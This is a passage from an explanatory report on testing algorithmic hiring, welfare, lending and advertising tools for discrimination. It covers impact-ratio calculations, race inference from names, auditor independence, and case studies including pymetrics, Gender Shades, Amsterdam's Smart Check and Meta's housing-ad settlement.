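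In a disparate-impact case, an employer can try to justify a large gap with evidence that its tool is valid. Even a valid tool may be hard to defend if a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same purpose. Bommasani and colleagues could not determine whether such an alternative existed for any pymetrics model. The 82 positions they identified would therefore give an investigator reason to question the employers, some of whom may be able to justify the gaps.

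To build a model, pymetrics compares the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role with those of random people in its database. The resulting model identifies applicants who resemble the current staff. Those applicants may not perform better in the job than others, and the impact ratios don't measure whether they do.

### Applicants who do not state their race or sex

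About 60% of the pymetrics applicants did not state their race, so the researchers had to exclude them. The researchers think this led them to undercount adverse impact, because many affected people were missing from the data and many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. But applicants who withhold their race may fare differently from those who state it, so the actual gap at any one position could be larger or smaller than the measured gap.

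A tester can calculate how much the missing people might matter. Gerchick and colleagues did this for New York's bias audits, where missing data are common. Suppose that n people in a group stated their race or sex, that the tool selected a of them, and that x other applicants stated nothing. If all x belonged to the group, its selection rate would lie between two limits:

a / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (a + x) / (n + x)

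The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected all the missing people, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all.

Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, while another 20 applicants do not state their sex. The reported impact ratio for women is 0.90. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate would be between 45/120 (37.5%) and 65/120 (54.2%), depending on how many of them the tool selected. Dividing by the men's rate of 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.75 and 1.08. The tool appears to pass the four-fifths rule comfortably, but the 20 missing answers mean its true ratio could be below the 0.80 threshold.

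Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing people probably do not all belong to one group. They recommend that auditors also publish the selection rate of people who gave no answer, which may narrow the range. In the example, if the tool selected nine of the 20, at most 11 can be rejected women, so the women's rate cannot fall below 45/111, or 40.5%. Dividing that by the men's reported rate of 50% gives a ratio of 0.81, which passes. But if the 11 rejected people were all women and the nine selected people were all men, the men's rate would rise to 59/109, or 54.1%, and the ratio would drop back to 0.75. A range that holds the other group's rate fixed can therefore be too narrow.

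When most people give no answer, the limits are so wide that the tester learns almost nothing from them. For the pymetrics records as a whole, the formula allows a selection rate for Black applicants from roughly 3% to 97%. The tester then has to get better data or estimate what is missing.

### Inferring race from a name and address

US lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race unless the loan is a mortgage, yet the law forbids them to discriminate by race. Regulators and lenders often deal with this by estimating race from surnames and addresses. The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each racial group, according to the census, and adjusts that share for where the person lives:

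P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here P(r | s) is the probability that someone with surname s belongs to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of group r that lives in area g. The denominator sums over all groups so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black. A person with that surname lives in an area that is home to one in every 10,000 White Americans and four in every 10,000 Black Americans. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its rate per 10,000 gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black, so the probability that the person is Black is 1.6 / (0.6 + 1.6), or 73%. A tester who assigns each person to the most likely group would count this person as Black.

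Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, checked a version of the method that also uses first names. They applied it to 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where people state their race when they register. It correctly labelled 81% of voters overall, but only 65% of Black voters compared with 91% of White voters. It labelled 32% of Black voters as White.

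If such errors were random, they would make a gap look smaller, because each labelled group would contain members of the other. Among the Black and White voters in the North Carolina data, about 77% of those the method labelled Black were Black, and about 89% of those it labelled White were White. Suppose a tool selects 50% of White people and 38% of Black people, an impact ratio of 0.76. If the labelling errors were unrelated to who was selected, the tester would measure rates of 48.7% and 40.7%, a ratio of 0.84, and the tool would pass.

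The errors follow a pattern. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is often untrue because relatives live near one another. According to *STRATA* (2025), it often classes members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White. About 10% of people have surnames missing from the census table. For them, according to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026), the method starts from the national average, which gives no clue to their race. The method is also likely to misclassify a woman who takes the surname of a husband of another race. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) finds that these errors do not average out if such women differ from others in the outcome under study.

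Inferred race can also exaggerate a gap. Xin and colleagues assigned each North Carolina voter the average car-insurance premium quoted to a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postcode area. By stated race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. Random errors in inferred race would have reduced the measured gap to $1.71, but the gap by inferred race was $3.42. It was larger because the method is more likely to label people as Black if they live in mostly Black areas, where premiums were higher.

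In lending, the errors have distorted results in both directions. Xin and colleagues cite two mortgage studies in which BISG tended to exaggerate racial gaps. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found that it understated the gap in small-business lending. They studied about 12,000 applicants on an online marketplace and used LinkedIn photographs to estimate how others would perceive each applicant's race. By this measure, lenders approved non-Black applicants 2.3 percentage points more often than Black applicants. With BISG, the gap was 1.3 points. The photographs are also imperfect, but in a separate set of loans they matched people's stated race better than BISG did (a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.52).

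Greenwald and colleagues suggest that lenders may be responding to how regulators check them. A lender can improve its measured record by approving more people whom the algorithm classifies as Black, including some who are not Black, without treating Black applicants any better. Xin and colleagues propose using tests with inferred race to find possible problems, not as a definitive measure of discrimination. They also point to an alternative from UK government work, in which a trusted third party holds people's real demographic data and runs the test without passing it to the company.

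### Groups and characteristics that tests leave out

A report may omit a group because too few of its members are in the data. New York's rules let an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and Gerchick and colleagues found that this often removed Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants from the results. For pymetrics, fewer than half of the 1,746 positions had enough applicants of known race to test for adverse impact on Black applicants.

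A test may detect only a very large gap, even when a group is large enough to include. Suppose a tool selects 174 of 300 White applicants and 12 of 30 Black applicants. The selection rates are 58% and 40% and the impact ratio is 0.69, but z is only 1.9, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A report that listed this result under "no adverse impact" would be misleading unless it also gave the numbers.

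Testing combinations of characteristics can reveal gaps that a separate test of each would miss. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact on women in 1.75% of positions when they compared only men with women. When they combined race and sex, they found adverse impact on Black women in 8.5% of positions, which received 44% of Black women's applications. They found adverse impact on Black men in 9.7% of positions, so most of the difference seems to come from race, but a test of sex alone would have made the tool look almost unbiased.

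Many tests cover only race and sex. Almost every New York audit that Gerchick and colleagues read examined only the categories the city requires, which leave out age, disability and pregnancy. The pymetrics games measure several traits, including processing speed, which tends to decline with age. Comparing racial groups cannot show whether that puts older applicants at a disadvantage. Disability is particularly difficult to test because it covers so many conditions. A timed game might be impossible for someone with a hand tremor but no problem for someone who is deaf, so an average over all disabled applicants could look acceptable while the tool excluded some of them entirely.

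### Cut-offs and conditions that change after the test

A tool's impact ratio depends on how each employer uses its scores. Bommasani and colleagues counted every pymetrics score above 0.5 as a recommendation, as the company does in its own research. Some clients sort applicants into three or five bands, and a client that interviews only people in the top band may have a much larger gap. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors measure gaps along the whole range of scores, so that an employer can look up the gap at the cut-off it uses. They also found that employers could rely on audits that pooled data from several companies, and that readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that published the audit.

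A gap can also change while the software and the cut-off stay the same. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, call this fairness drift. They trained models on data from 2013 operations at US veterans' hospitals to predict which patients would die, return to hospital or develop pneumonia within 30 days. They then tracked the models' performance until 2023 on more than 1.5 million later operations.

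The pneumonia model became less accurate for everyone, but its accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. Updating the model improved its accuracy for both groups, but the new gap remained. Updating the readmission model, by contrast, brought the gap in accuracy between men and women nearly back to its original size. The pneumonia model's estimated probabilities had also differed in reliability between men and women, and that gap closed only because they grew less reliable for men while staying about as reliable for women.

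*Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) describes a clearer cause of drift. Cook County, which includes Chicago, bases property taxes on its own estimates of home values, which it revises every three years. For a long time it overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid too much tax. The county switched to a new machine-learning system in Chicago in 2021, in the northern suburbs in 2022 and in the southern suburbs in 2023.

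Liu measured how the ratio of the county's estimate to the sale price changed as homes became more expensive. A negative slope means that the county overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones. In Chicago the slope was −0.43 before the reform, and the new system roughly halved it. The link between overvaluation and a neighbourhood's share of minority residents also seemed to weaken, though this result is less certain. In the northern suburbs, where the old estimates were already fairly accurate, the slope barely changed.

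In the southern suburbs, the slope moved from −0.46 to −0.38 before the county revised any estimates. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. If the county values a $100,000 home at $120,000, the owner pays too much, but if the price then rises to $150,000, the same estimate is too low. Rising prices had therefore corrected part of the problem by the time the new system arrived in 2023. Prices then stalled where they had risen fastest, which left the new estimates there too high, and Liu found no detectable improvement in the slope.

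A tester would have credited the software with a large gain in fairness by looking only at Chicago, but would have found none by looking only at the southern suburbs. Liu argues that auditors should repeat their tests when the market moves, not just once a year. Liu did not study hiring, but the same reasoning applies there if an employer starts recruiting from different schools or a recession changes who applies.

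### What a well-made test does establish

A well-made test of a hiring tool covers one job, uses the employer's own applicants and actual cut-off, and reports how many people did not give their race or sex. If it shows that the tool selected 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,700 of 10,000 women, with no answers missing, then the women advanced less often, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. This conclusion does not depend on what the developer intended or on a particular definition of fairness. A large gap of this kind can also be enough to start an investigation, as Bommasani and colleagues point out.

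A good test can also give reassurance. Suppose the tool had selected 5,000 of the men and 4,950 of the women. The measured gap is half a percentage point, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 points either way, so the data are consistent with anything from a 0.9-point gap in favour of women to a 1.9-point gap in favour of men. The tester can reasonably rule out a large gap in how the tool treated applicants like these, which is much more informative than a finding of "no significant difference" among 30 people.

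A tester with access to the software can run it repeatedly on the same people. A human recruiter cannot judge the same 939 people 495 times without tiring or remembering them, but pymetrics could run its models on them again. A developer can also score one set of applicants with two versions of a tool and compare the gaps between groups and the accuracy of the predictions. Obermeyer and colleagues did this when they changed what the hospital model predicted and kept the patients the same. This comparison gives direct evidence on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, but an outsider who sees only selection rates cannot make it.

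## Who does the testing, with what access, and who pays

The tester's access limits what a bias test can show, and who pays the tester may affect how frankly they report the results.

| Tester | Usual access | Questions this access can answer | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | Training data, the model and any deployment records the company holds | Why a gap arises, and whether another model would reduce it | The company |
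| An auditor the company hires | Whatever the contract allows, from documents alone to source code | Whether the company followed its stated procedure, and more if the auditor gets the data | The company |
| An auditor assigned by a regulator | Whatever the law lets the regulator demand | Potentially all of these, and how companies compare | A common fund or public money |
| Journalists and academics | Outputs, public records and sometimes company data | Whether a name changes the result, or whether groups fare differently | Publishers, grants and sometimes the company |

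### What each tester can see

Internal testers usually have the most access, although a developer may lack the records of the employers that use its tool. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that companies rarely share internal audits and that outsiders do not regard them as independent. Amazon, for example, did not announce that its CV-screening tool was biased against women. A Reuters reporter uncovered the story a few years later, according to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*.

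Outsiders often start with outputs. Anyone who can send requests to a language model can run a paired test without seeing its code. ProPublica had COMPAS scores and arrest records, which were enough to compare error rates but not to show how the tool produced a score. Company records allow more detailed testing. Bommasani and colleagues could look for gaps job by job because pymetrics gave them its records, under an agreement that barred the company from editing or vetoing the research.

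Auditors disagree about how much access is enough. An academic paper argues in its title that "black-box" access (inputs and outputs only) is insufficient for a rigorous audit. mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a reply by someone who does such audits for a living, dismisses the paper as academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. How much access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is meant to find out. Inputs and outputs can show that changing a name changes the result, but usually not whether the developer could have built a less discriminatory alternative.

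A hired auditor's access depends on the contract. HireVue, which sells video interviews and hiring tests, hired the auditing firm O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). According to Brookings, ORCAA reviewed the documents for one test and interviewed staff and others, but did not analyse HireVue's data or test its models. HireVue's chief data scientist disputed any suggestion of limits, saying in HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022) that the company supplied every analysis ORCAA requested. But an auditor who relies on the company's figures has not checked them independently.

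HireVue then quoted ORCAA in a press release as finding that the company's predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The Markup's *Can auditing eliminate bias from algorithms* (2021) recounts that critics called this a publicity stunt because the audit covered only a test for early-career candidates. HireVue replied that anyone could read the report, but Brookings objects that readers first had to accept a nondisclosure agreement.

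Some hired auditors check the company's own bias test instead of running one. BABL AI (2023), which audited pymetrics for New York, gave its opinion on "the bias testing and results presented by Company". In a summary of a similar audit, HackerRank lists inspecting documents, interviewing employees, watching selected analyses and looking at samples of the test data. These steps can catch a wrong formula or a missing group but can easily miss a problem in data the auditor never sees. A company can also select the data it provides or present its system favourably.

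Auditors of large online platforms in the European Union work in much the same way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires these platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The reports concern duties such as protecting children from targeted advertising, not discrimination. The auditors used techniques from financial auditing, and their methods and technical depth varied widely. The paper also cites a study of TikTok that shows why an auditor should not rely on a company's explanations. The researchers set up accounts that never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos these accounts received.

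### When the audited company chooses and pays

A company that chooses its auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor who reports a serious problem may lose the next contract. Brookings argues that the need to sell audits will ultimately determine which auditors survive. BABL AI states that its fee does not depend on its decision. That removes any direct reward for a favourable opinion, but the client still decides whom to hire next year, which New York's independence rule permits.

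Brookings also observes that academics with other income audited pymetrics more thoroughly than ORCAA, which depends on auditing for income, audited HireVue. Two audits are too few to separate the effect of money from their other differences. Much better evidence comes from pollution control in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. So some auditors were probably skipping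 measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their study covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of the plants for four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
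2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

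The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end, the researchers also re-checked a sample of these plants, so they could compare reported with actual pollution in both groups. The table gives the results for particles in boiler smoke.

| Share of readings just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
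| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Independent re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Auditors hired by the plants reported only 7% of readings above the particle limit, but 59% were above it when re-checked. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest firms.

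Pollution also fell at the plants with assigned auditors. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution readings were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. Capping a few extreme readings shrinks the estimated difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

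The regulator's penalties help explain why the dirtiest plants responded. The regulator threatened closure or ordered a power cut in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues cannot tell how much each change contributed, because they introduced the changes together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every assigned auditor became eligible for it at once. The experiment also lasted only two years, and re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

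### How far the result carries over to AI

AI auditors face the same conflict of interest when the company they audit hires them. Duflo and colleagues believe the problem exists in every market for outside audits. In every such market they knew of in 2013, the audited firm hired the auditor directly. But they caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

The biggest difference is how clearly the rules define what to measure. Gujarat's limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so a re-checker could measure the same thing at the same chimney. Two honest auditors of a hiring tool may report different impact ratios because one pools several jobs or uses a different cut-off. A re-check would then reveal a disagreement about method, and there would be no agreed figure on which to base an accuracy bonus.

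A regulator could set the jobs, groups, cut-off and formula in advance. Re-checking an audit might then be easier than in Gujarat, because saved applicant data stays the same, while smoke changes from week to week. But an auditor who earns a bonus for calculating one ratio correctly has little reason to look for problems the ratio misses, such as a game that a disabled applicant cannot play.

An AI auditor may need months to understand a complex system. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year when the work takes this kind of time to learn. The plants in Gujarat expected the regulator to act on what it learned, so accurate audits of AI systems may change little without a similar threat of enforcement.

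### The 2020 audit of pymetrics

Without a prescribed standard, the company and the auditor have to agree on what to test. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how the researchers did this with pymetrics, which makes game-based hiring tests. Northeastern University signed a contract with the company in March 2020, and the researchers carried out the audit that summer. pymetrics paid the university, not the researchers personally, in full before it received the findings.

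The researchers could publish whatever they found, after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. Only source code, data and internal manuals stayed confidential, and the researchers did not reveal their tests in advance. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson has published the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted report that the audit team wrote alone. The lead auditor promised not to work for a competitor. Four of the academic paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, but the paper states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

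The auditors received the company's code, working files from seven client projects, and the full data for one of them. They examined five questions:

- **Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?** It did, for men and women and for five racial and ethnic categories.
- **Did the models use race or sex as an input?** They did not.
- **Could a client get a biased model past the check by supplying manipulated data?** The auditors tried and failed.
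- **Could an employee release a biased model?** The software did not prevent it. pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.
- **Did the way pymetrics prepared its data distort the check?** Some groups had more missing game results than others, but filling the gaps in different ways barely changed the impact ratios.

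The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, within stated limits. They had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of race and sex. They did not audit the company's yearly checks on real applicants or examine whether the games predict job performance. They also assumed that pymetrics was acting in good faith, which Brookings says auditors should generally not do.

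They also could not directly check whether the people in the company's fairness test resembled the applicants for a particular job. Any mismatch might help explain the adverse impact that Bommasani and colleagues later found in deployment records.

*A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022) cites the audit as an example of developers limiting auditors to a narrow set of concerns, and argues that auditors must also ask whether a tool can reveal ability at all. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) urges the conference, which had published the audit, to go beyond individual funding disclosures in managing conflicts of interest.

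Wilson and colleagues argued that a norm of unpaid audits would exclude researchers and journalists without other funding and exploit graduate students. Wilson later told HR Brew that he did not feel qualified to judge the games because he is not a cognitive scientist. The company's chief executive said that a study of their validity was under review. The auditors left out combinations of race and sex partly because the company might face a legal challenge if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standthat regulators do not recognise. These explanations for the audit's limits are reasonable, but a client who heard only that pymetrics had passed could wrongly assume that the auditors had checked whether the games identify good workers.

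### Accreditation and professional standards

Financial auditors follow detailed standards, can face lawsuits for negligence and answer to an oversight board. Soon after the pymetrics audit, Brookings found no equivalent for algorithm auditors. If an auditor cleared a tool and the tool's maker then lost a discrimination case, the auditor would share liability only if its contract required it. Financial auditors also fail, as Ernst & Young did when it missed an alleged $2 billion fraud at the payments company Wirecard. But that failure became public and damaged the firm's reputation, whereas the harm from a biased hiring tool is hard to identify and may never be traced to a poor audit.

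In 2022 HR Brew reported that the industry had no accepted standard for an AI audit. Ryan Carrier, the head of ForHumanity, called the HireVue and pymetrics audits "a consulting gig". He wanted independent standards and certified practitioners, as in other industries, and ForHumanity, a non-profit, had launched a certification course for AI auditors. Another expert in the same article thought a good standard might take "a decade or two" and proposed starting with the four-fifths rule.

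Parts of such a system now exist. BABL AI says it meets the definitions of independence set by ForHumanity and by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on corporate accounting. The EU has set rules on the independence and professional qualifications of auditors of large platforms. But these rules require only that evidence be relevant, sufficient and reliable, with little detail on how much is enough. Solarova and colleagues add that publicly funded auditors and rotating audit firms have received little attention.

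In 2025, Verma and colleagues wrote that AI auditing still lacked the established tools, measures and expertise of financial auditing. So although an employer can ask whether an auditor is certified, it has to read the audit report to learn what the auditor tested.

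## Whether finding bias leads to less of it

A bias test reduces discrimination only if somebody changes the system afterwards and the change works for future applicants. A company can ignore the test report. A fix can also appear to work on old records and then fail in use, as it did in Amsterdam.

### The main repairs

A developer who finds a gap can change what the tool predicts, the data it learns from, the model or the cut-off. The deployer can also stop using the tool.

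Changing what a tool predicts can reduce bias. On the hospital's records, predicting flare-ups of illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-scoring patients. If a tool predicts the wrong thing, better data or a better model will only help it predict that more accurately. But the developer needs a record of the right thing, and an employer that distrusts its supervisors' ratings may have no better record of job performance.

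The developer can change the data by adding people from groups missing from the records, or by reweighting, which makes some past cases count more than others in training. Suppose a city has 100 old welfare files from group X and 100 from group Y, and caseworkers marked 60 of the X files and 40 of the Y files as suspicious. The developer gives each suspicious X file a weight of 50/60, or 0.83, and each other X file a weight of 50/40, or 1.25, and does the reverse for Y. Both groups now count as 50 suspicious files and 50 others, so group membership alone no longer helps the model predict which files were marked suspicious. Reweighting does not correct the marks, so if caseworkers wrongly marked some people as suspicious, the model still learns from those errors.

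The developer can change the model by removing an input that works as a proxy for group membership, or by penalising gaps between groups during training, which narrows the gaps but makes the model a little less accurate. The pymetrics models had a fairness constraint, but they still showed adverse impact for some positions when in use.

Moving the cut-off can shrink a gap without retraining. In the earlier example of 600 applicants, interviewing everyone above the median instead of the top 60 raises the impact ratio for women from 0.50 to 0.94, but the employer has to hold five times as many interviews. Separate cut-offs for men and women would close the gap with fewer interviews, but the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-offs by race or sex for employment tests.

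Amazon abandoned its CV-screening tool. That ended the tool's bias, but somebody still has to choose among the applicants, and whatever replaces the tool may be no fairer.

### Equally accurate models with different gaps

When engineers train a model twice on the same data, with slightly different inputs or another random starting point, the two versions often make a similar number of mistakes, but about different people. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. It arises because many inputs carry overlapping information, so models can reach the same accuracy in several ways.

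Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group would stay for two years. Model A relies heavily on unbroken employment, which counts against women who took time off to raise children. Model B relies more on a typing test.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Men recommended | 55 (45 would stay) | 47 (41 would stay) |
| Women recommended | 35 (30 would stay) | 43 (34 would stay) |
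| Everyone recommended | 90 (75 would stay) | 90 (75 would stay) |
| Correct predictions | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Impact ratio for women | 0.64 | 0.91 |

On these figures, the employer loses nothing by switching from A to B, which makes B a less discriminatory alternative. To search for one, a developer trains many models with different inputs, settings and starting points, discards those that are clearly less accurate than the original, and picks the remaining model with the smallest gap between groups.

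The best of several hundred models probably scored well partly by chance. With 100 people in each group, chance can easily move a measured gap by seven percentage points, so the chosen model's small gap may partly reflect which people were in the test. Its accuracy is uncertain too, since a result of 80% on 200 people has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. The developer should therefore test the chosen model again on people whose data wasn't used in the search.

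A search for a less biased model can achieve more when the models are less accurate. When two models disagree about whether someone will stay, one of them is wrong. So two models that are each right about 80% of people can disagree about at most 40% of them, and two that are each right about 95% can disagree about at most 10%.

A search also cannot remove a flaw that all the candidate models share. If every model predicts cost, the one with the smallest gap may still understate how ill Black patients are. Someone also has to decide how much accuracy to give up and when to stop looking, and US lenders make these decisions very differently, according to *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026). A developer that finds no better model has not proved that none exists. Its failed search is weak evidence of that if it tried ten models and stronger evidence if it tried thousands.

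### Gender Shades and public pressure

The best-known case of companies repairing a system after a bias test began with *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru found that two standard collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so a good overall score could hide failures on darker faces. They therefore assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and used them to test products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women.

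In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, two companies the first study had not named.

| Error rate for darker-skinned women | First test | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and Raji and Buolamwini found that error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. No court or regulator had ordered this, so publicity is the most likely cause. The companies also gave nothing up by fixing the fault, because recognising more faces makes a product better. By contrast, an employer whose tool disadvantages women may have to pay to fix it.

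There was no earlier test of Amazon and Kairos, so their high error rates in August 2018 do not show that they had failed to improve. If Amazon's error rate had been 50% a year earlier, it would have improved about as much as Microsoft did. The named companies may also have already been developing new versions, and they knew what kind of photographs the researchers used. Neither study measured whether anyone was treated better as a result, since the researchers tested the software on photographs and did not follow how customers used it.

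### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam wanted software to select welfare applications for investigation, with less bias and fewer investigations than when its caseworkers chose. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so wrongly flagging an applicant can do real harm. Lighthouse Reports got unusual access for *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025). Data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them the totals.

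The model, called Smart Check, used 15 variables, none of which stated an applicant's sex or ethnic background. It learned from past investigations and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Before the launch, the city tried it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators checked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one to get a wrong flag. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch citizens depended on the measure:

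| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model was harder on Dutch citizens, because a flag was more often wrong for them. The city chose to equalise the second measure, to spread needless investigations evenly across groups. It reweighted the training data by nationality, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished. The city did not try to correct other gaps, and the one between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Even so, the city wrote in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

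From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on every new application. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than non-Dutch citizens, the reverse of the original bias. The number of investigations rose, but the share that found something barely changed.

Lighthouse Reports has a good explanation for the extra investigations. More than half of the cases in the training data had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare, so a cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low. Raising it could easily have fixed this. The reason the bias reversed is less clear. The applicants and the stakes for them had both changed since the earlier trial, so the reweighting may not be the cause.

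The city chose to end the project, though under growing political pressure and with journalists watching. It had spent about five years and hundreds of thousands of euros, hired consultants, and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the plan, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. That article dates the end of the project to autumn 2024, but the journalists' technical account dates the city's announcement of it to late November 2023.

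During the pilot the model fully replaced the caseworkers' first screening, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. The city could have had caseworkers judge a random sample without seeing the scores. That comparison matters because the caseworkers had biases of their own and, in the earlier trial, had wrongly investigated women more often than men. Shelving Smart Check returned applicants to that process, and nobody knows whether they are better off. The results before the launch had looked successful, so testing stopped the faulty system after three months only because the city kept measuring after the launch.

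### Meta's housing advertisements

In 2016 ProPublica reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race. Later research found that even when an advertiser chose a neutral audience, Facebook's software could show a job or housing advertisement mainly to one sex or race, because it predicted who would click. The federal housing department investigated, and in June 2022 the Justice Department sued Facebook's owner, Meta, under the Fair Housing Act, the US law against housing discrimination. It alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and announced a settlement at the same time. Meta paid $115,054, which the Justice Department said was the largest penalty the Act then allowed. That is a trivial sum for a company of Meta's size, so the settlement mattered mainly for the changes it required.

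Meta had to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which corrects the delivery of an advertisement while it runs. Advertisements compete in an automated auction each time a user could see one. VRS checks which groups have seen a housing advertisement so far and raises or lowers its bid for the next user. The settlement measures the remaining gap as follows:

variance = ½ × Σ | group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of actual showings |

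The first share is weighted by how many advertisements of any kind each group saw in the previous 30 days. If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but women get 60% of the showings and men 40%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Meta would have to move one in ten showings from women to men to eliminate that variance. Users state their own sex, and Meta uses BISG to infer race from surnames and postcodes.

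The Justice Department and Meta agreed targets that rose in stages, and an outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, checked the results every four months. Meta met every target in early 2023, according to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), and again in the summer of 2024, according to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). For advertisements with more than 1,000 showings, the shares within each limit were:

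| Variance limit | Target, early 2023 | Result, Jan–Apr 2023 | Final target | Result, May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
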